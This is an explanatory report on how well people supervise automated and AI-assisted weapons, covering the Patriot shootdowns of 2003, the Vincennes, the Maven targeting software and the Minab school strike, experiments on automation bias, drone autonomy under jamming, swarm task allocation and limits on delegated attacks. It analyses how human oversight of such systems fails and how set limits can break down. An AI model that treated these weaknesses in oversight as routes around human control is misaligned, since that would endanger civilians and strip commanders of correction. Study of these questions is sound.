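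The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army ended the war very confident in it. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army would run into trouble, but his warning had no effect.

Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles, has more levels of automation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has described four modes. In three, a person must act before the ship fires, although the computer does more of the preparation in some than in others. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets conditions the crew has set beforehand, unless somebody intervenes. Officers can therefore make much of the judgement in advance, when they have time to debate which speeds and directions of approach should count as a threat. However,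 any mistake they don't catch then will affect what the ship fires at during an attack, when nobody has time to correct it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A US Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

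The British inquiry found a chain of causes:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a jet descending to land fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not display.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
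- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not concentrated on how to spot false alarms.

In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis on the accident, McCarthy observed that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed. The Ministry of Defence also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

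According to the British account, the crew chose to fire; they did not fail to stop an automatic launch. So a rule requiring human consent would not have saved the Tornado by itself. The crew had a wrong label and no quick way to check it, and they had been trained to believe it.

The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

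Commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. Hawley reports that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April 2003, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

There are two accounts of how that happened. One is a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made one another more believable, and the command centre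 ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that they prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

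The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. They may be closer than they look, since Hawley calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", and an investigator could have recorded it as an order to engage. Hawley wrote years later, but he had led much of the Army's research into the accidents, and his version accounts for more of the facts. If he is right, the safeguard that commanders added after the first shootdown helped to cause the second, because it meant that a routine order to get ready set off the launch.

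The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if senior officers rejected the board's advice. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told reporters he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

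After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries launched no more missiles in that campaign, but they also had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the restriction was never tested in a situation where it might have led to deaths.

### A reliable system that was often wrong when it fired

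Patriot did well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, and judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The board also noted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

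The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot wrongly engaged two of those aircraft. That is roughly one for every 20,000 flights, which would be a good rate for most systems. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its eleven engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same share, 18%, and calls it unacceptable.

These figures help explain why the crews trusted the system. For hours it tracked friendly aircraft and correctly did nothing, but when it identified a target, there was almost a one in five chance that the target was friendly. Operators judge a system's reliability mostly by the quiet hours, but their veto matters only in the rare moments when the system is about to fire. Where enemies are scarce, even a very accurate classifier will produce many false alarms for each real one.

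The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and a poor match for those conditions. Leaving most of the work to the computer makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but the board wanted more operator control for everything else, with new software, displays and training. The Army laboratory's researchers had already reached much the same view. Armed Forces Journal reported that they asked the Army to redesign the automation around effective operator control and to reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs.

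Patriot's involvement in a more recent friendly-fire case is unconfirmed. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s on 1 March 2026, and all the aircrew survived. A few days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a general belief that a Patriot was to blame, but noted that anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

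### The Vincennes, where the data was mostly right

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and associated it with a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain approved the missile launch based on those reports.

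The machine's data was largely correct, but the crew misread it. The inquiry attributed this to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which shaped how they interpreted what they saw, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The display also made the data harder to read than it needed to be, because it gave altitude as a number and a busy operator had to compare successive readings to tell a climb from a descent.

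The Vincennes crew would probably have spared the airliner if it had relied more on the computer, so Patriot doesn't show that operators should trust machines less in general. Both crews needed a quick way to find out which of two conflicting impressions was right, and neither had one it could use under pressure. Human approval can also introduce an error, as it did on the Vincennes, where the computer did not choose to fire.

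### Approving targets on a map

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for finding and planning strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the military uses it to carry out a strike. Computer-vision software marks possible targets in satellite or drone imagery with a yellow box. The user selects a target, and the system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user then picks from the ranking, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

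This is approval, because there is no strike if the user does nothing. But the deadline differs from the one in missile defence, where the incoming missile limits a Patriot crew to a minute and no commander can extend it. A strike on a building on a target list can usually wait until the next day, so the time a reviewer gets depends mostly on how many strikes the commander wants in a day.

Maven greatly raises that number. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. An anonymous official says computer vision increased speed tenfold and language models increased it a further fivefold. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of analytical rigour, but the comparison it cites covers output and staffing and doesn't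 include an error rate.

Public figures on accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but the reviewer is still there to catch mistakes. At those rates, a person who accepted every yellow box would have done worse than an analyst working alone.

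The best-known allegations of hurried approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army knew that about one in ten of those marks was wrong, and that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. It has acknowledged another system, the Gospel, which helps to produce targets such as buildings. No outside body has had enough access to establish how long reviewers took.

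### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts their joint total at more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The American use of Maven in the campaign is well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven had identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that five people familiar with the matter said Israel's military used Maven as well.

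More than 1,000 targets in a day is over forty an hour. Reviewers may have had more than ninety seconds for each one, because many people worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared some of the targets long before. But few reviewers would have had time to start again from the raw evidence, so the quality of the preparation was very important.

Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* described a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The second account is more specific and better fits how the software is built.

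CSIS cites reporting that the Pentagon used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early 2026. Nobody has published what the software contributed or what a person then approved, so the operation offers little evidence about supervision.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The section on accountability discusses what that responsibility amounts to in law. A strike on the first day of the war has also made it hard to avoid asking how much the human in the loop could find out.

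### The school at Minab

On 28 February at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and a UN mission counted 157. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry found the United States at fault. More than 120 days later, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

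Several news organisations, relying on officials who know the investigation, agree that the main error was in American intelligence, which had for years listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), satellite images had for almost ten years shown changes, such as new walls and entrances, that separated the school from the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main database that planners used for targets.

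Maven's share of the blame is disputed. Bloomberg reported that the system recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir, which builds the software, replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* held people responsible.

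If the staff did expect Maven to catch stale data, that was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Such evidence existed here, but the reviewers apparently did not have it, and as Semafor noted, someone with only the old information would have had little reason to question the target. Retired General David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but that is not very reassuring, because the person and the software would have been relying on the same wrong entry.

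Officers who receive outdated target information are expected to compare it with newer imagery before a strike, according to reporting cited by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Specialists in preventing civilian harm were supposed to provide another check, but Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon had cut such teams by about 90%, that Central Command's had gone from ten people to one, and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. If that is accurate, the military had increased the number of targets it could generate while removing many of the people whose job was to question them.

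A single disaster cannot show whether AI support makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined Maven's early use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars. He found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm, since a military fighting a more intense campaign might both adopt new software and kill more people. Still, the finding counts against the assumption that better data processing will make strikes safer by default.

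### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports can show that people trusted a machine too much, but not how common this is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme, on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden, with seven or ten seconds to answer.

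In most rounds the participant then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had finished extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the suggestion was correct. People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

How often people switched after advice from AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. The table shows the predicted chance of a switch at the lowest and highest levels of each measure, and at the level where that chance peaked.

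| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew nothing about AI were wary of it, people who knew a little relied on it most, and people who knew a lot relied on it less. Reliance was nine percentage points higher at its peak than at the top of the combined scale. That difference is large enough to matter across thousands of decisions, but it doesn't show people obeying whatever a machine tells them. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on the knowledge questions, so the right-hand end of that row depends on very few people.

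The switching rates in the table also don't measure bias alone, because they combine bad switches with sensible ones, such as changing a wrong answer after correct advice. The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is acceptable because identifying aircraft is a simple task done by junior personnel, but their participants hadn't trained for weeks and didn't have a commander waiting or a missile approaching.

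The order of events may matter even more. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start and a Maven user sees the yellow box before studying the building. People who have already formed a view can compare it with the machine's answer, so the experiment may understate how strongly a label influences people who see it first. It also suggests a simple safeguard when there is time, which is to have a reviewer judge the image before seeing the software's result.

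*Bias in the loop*, a more recent randomised experiment, examined how the reviewing task itself affects people. It had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in an annotation task, and varied the quality of the first three suggestions and the amount of correcting required. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Annotating pictures is very different from approving air strikes, but a targeting system that required one click to accept a suggestion and a written justification to reject it would create the same incentive, with much worse results.

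Ryseff (2024) argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that having the machine explain itself, an obvious remedy, tends to backfire. He writes that experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI system without making the pair more accurate. An explanation is unnecessary for a person who already knows the right answer, and mainly shows anyone else that the machine was thorough. At Minab, an explanation might have cited the site's long-standing entry as a military base, which would have sounded convincing.

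### Why watching a reliable system wears down attention

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then in charge of the Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had studied a similar problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved like a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, although the task was easy and they were trying.

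Staying alert for something that almost never happens is hard mental work, and nothing in the job rewards it. If a Patriot operator checks a hundred classifications and the computer is right each time, the next check feels like a waste. Skipping it usually has no consequences, which makes it easier to skip the one after. More reliable equipment can make this worse, because an operator who would stay alert if the system made a mistake every hour gets almost no practice at catching mistakes when it makes one every two years.

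The operator also gradually loses the knowledge needed to intervene. Someone who directs each engagement by hand knows which aircraft took off ten minutes ago and which radar has been giving trouble, but someone who only monitors has to work this out when the alarm sounds. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as this scramble. Over months, monitoring also reduces hands-on skill, so an operator may notice that something is wrong and still not know what to do about it.

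Inattention is a bigger problem for veto than for approval. An approving operator has to act before each shot, and even a careless click makes them look at the screen. A vetoing operator can be inattentive for a whole shift with no sign of it. But approval loses this advantage as requests become frequent. A reviewer who approves forty targets an hour, nearly all of them valid, is in much the same position as someone watching a pointer for a double jump.

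### When supervision can work

Defenders of supervised weapons reply that these failures came from bad conditions, not from supervision itself. They argue that a person can catch a machine's errors given enough time, a source of information the machine did not use, and proper training. The best support for this argument is the Tornado inquiry, which found that a short delay would probably have changed the classification, that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft, and that training had left out false alarms. These are judgements about what would have happened, but the investigators had the aircraft's recorder and the crew's statements to work from.

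The most consistent evidence is that supervisors need independent information that could contradict the first judgment. It was missing in the Tornado shootdown, where the only working check was an IFF signal that never came, and at Minab, where the reviewers' picture apparently came from the same outdated file as the target. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the operators had several reports that seemed to confirm one another, but all of them were about the same false missile.

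Time helps when people use it to look for such information. The Vincennes crew had several minutes and accurate data but still misread a climbing airliner. For Minab, the analyst's note was years old and the target was a fixed building. Commanders could have had more time by attacking fewer targets on the first day, although they would have lost some surprise, which has real military value.

The experiments offer modest support for training. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who did better in the practice rounds were less likely to change their answers. Ryseff recommends that soldiers work with AI systems repeatedly under realistic conditions until they have a sense of when the machine goes wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) similarly argues that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. That is hard to learn from a system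 that is nearly always right, so trainers have to plant more errors in exercises than a crew would meet in real life.

Hawley agrees that training matters, and lists air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers as places where people run dangerous systems reliably. But he doubts that many crews can reach that standard. He writes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one, and after 35 years he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for someone who mostly watches. The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003, and trainees now learn to question the computer's classifications and practise on incidents like the two shootdowns. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, total training time had not grown much, the Army still moved soldiers out of the job before they had mastered it, and crews in tests still made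 the same kind of mistake when events were unexpected.

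## Full delegation: weapons and swarms that choose targets within set limits

Commanders who can't count on a supervisor to catch a machine's mistake in the last minute can try to prevent it by setting limits before launch. Under full delegation, they may have no influence after that. Landmines are an old example. They attack whatever sets them off, with no person involved, although the American directive on autonomous weapons excludes them. Newer weapons can move, search and tell some objects from others, so the limits on them have to cover much more.

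### From finishing an attack to choosing a target

The smallest step leaves the choice of target with a person. A pilot flies a small drone by radio, sees a vehicle through its camera and marks it. Software then tracks the marked object and steers towards it, so the attack continues even if the pilot's video breaks up. This is called terminal guidance, after the last stage of the flight, which UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* puts at the final several hundred metres. Because the pilot has selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous in American terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts "fire and forget" missiles in the same category.

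The Israeli Harpy goes further. Its crew launches it into an area where they expect air defence radars, and it can circle there for up to nine hours, scanning for radar signals and diving on any source it finds. Soldiers call it a loitering munition because it waits in the air for a target. Waiting helps because radar crews often switch off their radars when they fear an attack, which leaves an ordinary radar-homing missile with no signal to follow. Rešlová's teaching case on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) website, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints this description.

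A Harpy crew chooses a place, a period and a type of target, but usually not the particular radar that the weapon will hit. Leaving that choice to the weapon makes it autonomous under the US definition. Just Security calls the Harpy only "arguably" autonomous, and the caution is fair because a crew could also launch one at a single radar whose position they already know. The crew would then have selected the target, and the weapon would be operating semi-autonomously.

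The Harpy has caused less alarm than newer weapons, partly because it homes in on strong military radar signals, which are distinctive. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child won't be carrying a powerful radar, whereas software that works from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. But a radar signal doesn't show who is near the radar.

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, but they don't necessarily choose their own targets. A large group of drones that don't coordinate is not a swarm, or as War on the Rocks puts it, "a deluge is not a swarm." If a person picks five parked launchers and a swarm works out which drone will hit which, the swarm is semi-autonomous. If the person tells the same swarm to attack any launcher it can find in the valley, it is autonomous, even if the drones coordinate in exactly the same way.

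### Why jamming pushes armed forces towards delegation

A pilot flying a drone by radio sends it commands and receives pictures back, and a jammer covers one or both signals with noise. The radio link tends to be weakest near the target, because defenders put jammers beside what they want to protect and because a drone that descends to strike can drop out of the pilot's line of sight. Jammers in Ukraine once protected only the most valuable equipment, but The Christian Science Monitor reported that they had become common in trenches and on regular vehicles.

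The same article cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in 2024 that most units' first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed, were hitting their targets 30% to 50% of the time. For new pilots, the rate was as low as 10%. The official named jamming as the main problem and expected AI to raise the rate to around 80%.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports a larger gain. It found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since raising the success rate from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of attempts per success from about seven to fewer than two.

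The size of the benefit depends on who was flying before. A 75% success rate is only one and a half to two and a half times better than the official's 30% to 50%. The people interviewed also included companies that sell the software, and CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. Even the smaller improvement would make most armies want the software, especially when one Ukrainian company sells its cheapest guidance module for $150, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

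Individual pilots describe the same pressure. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one says he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the extra guidance.

But these figures support terminal guidance, not letting a machine choose its target. If the link fails 500 metres from a tank, the pilot has usually seen the tank already, and the software only has to guide the drone into it. When the drone is still 50 kilometres from a road that supply lorries use, nobody has yet seen the lorry it will hit. If the link fails then, the force must send the drone to fixed coordinates, restore the link or let the drone find a lorry by itself. The case for full delegation is therefore stronger as distance increases and when targets move.

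According to Trench Art, AI targeting became common on short-range Ukrainian drones in 2025 and on mid-range ones in 2026. The Strategist reports that drones operating more than 100 kilometres away have severely disrupted Russian supply lines.

Armies can also counter jamming without delegating the choice of target, by keeping a person in contact with the drone. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, though the cable brings its own restrictions. Drones can also relay signals for one another, as Russia's increasingly do. Jamming still makes delegation attractive, because an enemy can disarm a weapon that needs a pilot's consent to attack by jamming its link to the pilot.

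Besides countering jamming, autonomy would let Ukrainian drone pilots, whom Russia hunts, launch from farther away. It could also ease Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Walrus", a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that a single operator could control strikes on several targets at once. However, the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* found Ukrainian developers cautious about defence systems that rely entirely on AI.

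### How a swarm shares out its tasks

One common method is an auction. Suppose three drones, A, B and C, have to search three areas. Each drone works out how many minutes it would need to reach and search each area, and sends those numbers to the others as bids.

| Drone | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 8 |

The lowest bid wins, so A gets North with a bid of 4 minutes. C then gets Centre with 7, the lowest remaining bid, and B has to take South with 12. The three searches use 23 minutes of flying in total, and the last one ends after 12 minutes.

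The drones can improve on this plan by trading areas. If B and C swap, their combined time falls from 19 minutes to 17. If A and B then swap, theirs falls from 13 to 11. Now A has Centre, B has North and C has South. The total is 19 minutes, the lowest possible, and the last search ends after 8 minutes. But the better plan took two more rounds of messages, so a swarm under fire might do better to accept the first plan and start moving.

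Suppose a gunner shoots down C. A and B detect that its messages have stopped and hold a new auction for South. They would do the same if C had only lost its radio, and then two drones would be searching South. This duplication wastes a few minutes in a search, but in an attack it could send a second warhead at a vehicle that the first has already destroyed, perhaps with rescuers around it.

The programmers decide what goes into the bids, which in this example is only time. The auction determines which drone goes where, but not whether anyone has to approve an attack on what the drone finds there.

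An auction is one of several ways to control a swarm. Scharre (2014) argued in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* that cooperating robots could bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield. A follow-up article, *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), set out four models of control, from the most centralised to the least. The table adds what would probably happen under each model if one vehicle failed.

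| Model | How the vehicles coordinate | What it needs from communications | If one vehicle fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects all the data and gives each vehicle its task | High-capacity links between every vehicle and the planner | The planner reassigns the task, but if the planner itself fails, the whole swarm loses direction |
| Hierarchical | Squad leaders direct small groups and take orders from above | Good links up and down the chain, with less traffic at the top | An ordinary loss affects one squad, while the loss of a leader leaves its squad without direction until another takes over |
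| Consensus | Vehicles vote or bid among themselves | Low-capacity links between vehicles | The others vote or bid again, with some delay and a risk of duplicated work |
| Emergent | Each vehicle reacts to what its neighbours do, like a bird in a flock | No direct messages | The neighbours adjust, but nothing guarantees that any of them takes over the lost task |

A central planner can usually find a good plan faster than vehicles that decide for themselves, and its operators can predict what each vehicle will do, but the plan can fail when the situation changes. If the vehicles instead act without a central controller or messages between them, an enemy can't jam their communications or take over the whole group by capturing one controller. However, nobody can predict exactly what each vehicle will do, which is a much more serious problem when the swarm is armed than when it is mapping a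 forest.

Scharre illustrates the resilience of loose control with the American paratroopers who were scattered over Normandy in 1944. They fought effectively on guidance as simple as running towards gunfire and shooting anyone dressed differently. The same guidance could be dangerous in a machine because, taken literally, it includes French farmers. The paratroopers knew without being told not to shoot them, but a machine would need that exception in its program.

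Scharre thinks the best swarm would use a good connection when it had one and fall back on decentralised control when it didn't. This makes sense as engineering, but the swarm becomes least predictable just when its commander loses contact with it. Operators would need to train with both kinds of behaviour. He also suggests dividing the human work, with one person monitoring the vehicles, another setting goals and a third approving the use of force, which would affect how many machines each person can direct.

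### The limits that replace moment-to-moment control

Suppose a commander sends six drones to search a valley ten kilometres square for missile launchers. They have forty minutes, may attack only launchers, and carry one warhead each. A radio message can call them back. These instructions contain the main kinds of limit a commander can set. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC recommended legally binding limits on target type, duration, area and scale, together with a ban on autonomous weapons aimed directly at people.

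#### Area

The boundary keeps the drones away from places the commander hasn't checked. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone found and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that people had drawn.

An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, a drone can compare its camera view with stored pictures of the ground, but snow can make the ground look different. A drone that misjudges its position by two kilometres may attack a village outside the boundary while calculating that it is still inside. The boundary also doesn't stop people from entering the area after the mission is approved. A bus that was 30 kilometres away when the commander gave approval can be in the middle of the valley before the forty minutes are up.

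#### Duration

A time limit caps how old the commander's information can get. The scattered tank formation that Just Security describes changed completely within twenty minutes of being spotted. A Harpy can loiter for nine hours, long enough for a front line to move or a ceasefire to begin.

Shorter time limits are safer but less efficient, because more drones will run out of time before finding a target. The commander must also decide what an armed drone does when its time runs out. It might fly home, come down in an empty field or destroy itself, but each option requires a suitable place and a working drone.

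#### Target type

The drones look for a pattern because they can't look for "launchers" as a person understands the word. They treat anything close enough to the pattern as a match. The ICRC calls this pattern a "target profile" and describes it as a generalised approximation of a type of target.

Rare targets make this harder, as they did for Patriot. If the valley holds two launchers and 200 timber lorries, and the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 2% of lorries for launchers, it will mark an average of 1.8 launchers and 4 lorries. About four of the six drones would then attack lorries, even though the software looks very accurate in a test.

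Public figures on targeting software rarely include false alarms, when the software marks something that isn't a target. These matter more here than missed targets, which are mostly a military problem, because false alarms can kill the wrong people. The head of Ukraine's defence AI centre told The Strategist that software in its Delta battlefield system detects about 70% of enemy hardware, in roughly 2.2 seconds. The founder of a German company told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. Neither figure includes the false alarm rate. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces also told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see.

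Enemies also try to deceive the software. After Operation Spiderweb, Russia put tyres and different paint on its aircraft to make them look less like the images stored in a drone. CSIS found that recognition software can also detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, so deception does not always favour the defender. The more worrying trick would be to make a protected object resemble a target, for instance by putting a radar transmitter on the roof of a clinic. A weapon that matches only the radar signal could then attack a building that a person who knew it might have spared.

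#### Number of attacks

A cap on attacks limits the damage when the other limits fail. Drones that destroy themselves on impact have a natural cap of one each. For reusable drones that carry several weapons, the cap depends on an accurate count. If the commander allows three attacks for the whole swarm and the drones lose contact with one another, each may calculate that three remain. Giving every drone a fixed allowance before launch avoids this, although a drone that finds no target can't pass its allowance to one that does.

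#### Recall

Recall is the limit closest to a human veto, but it needs a working communications link. If the commander delegated the attack because the enemy was jamming, the recall message may not arrive. Designers could instead make the drones stop unless they keep receiving permission, but then the enemy could stop them by jamming, which delegation was meant to prevent. Recall is more useful when commanders delegate for speed or numbers and the link is good.

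#### Faults that every copy shares

All these limits can fail in six drones at once if the six run the same software, because identical programs are likely to make the same mistake when given the same unusual lorry in the same light. Soldiers make different mistakes, and one of them may stop another.

Suppose each of ten drones has a 1% chance of attacking a bus. If their errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one attacks a bus, and almost no chance that all ten do. If the error comes from a shared fault, there is a 1% chance that all ten attack. The average number of wrongful attacks is the same, but the shared fault can produce a massacre. A shared fault also weakens any safeguard in which one drone checks another's identification, unless the two use different software or sensors.

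Testing can find some shared faults, but drone software in Ukraine changes quickly. CSIS reports that recognition models need continuous updates to keep up with new methods of evasion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon directive requires a weapon to be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning. A force that updates its drones every week will struggle to repeat a thorough test each time, but if it delays updates, it may be using software the enemy has already learned to fool.

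### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people rests on one short passage in a UN report on Libya's civil war. *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) transmitted the report, which describes how forces allied with the Tripoli government pursued convoys and retreating fighters in 2020 using remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. According to the report, the weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

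The word "or" in the passage means that any given attack might have come from a piloted aircraft. A drone programmed to work without a link might still have had one at the time. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

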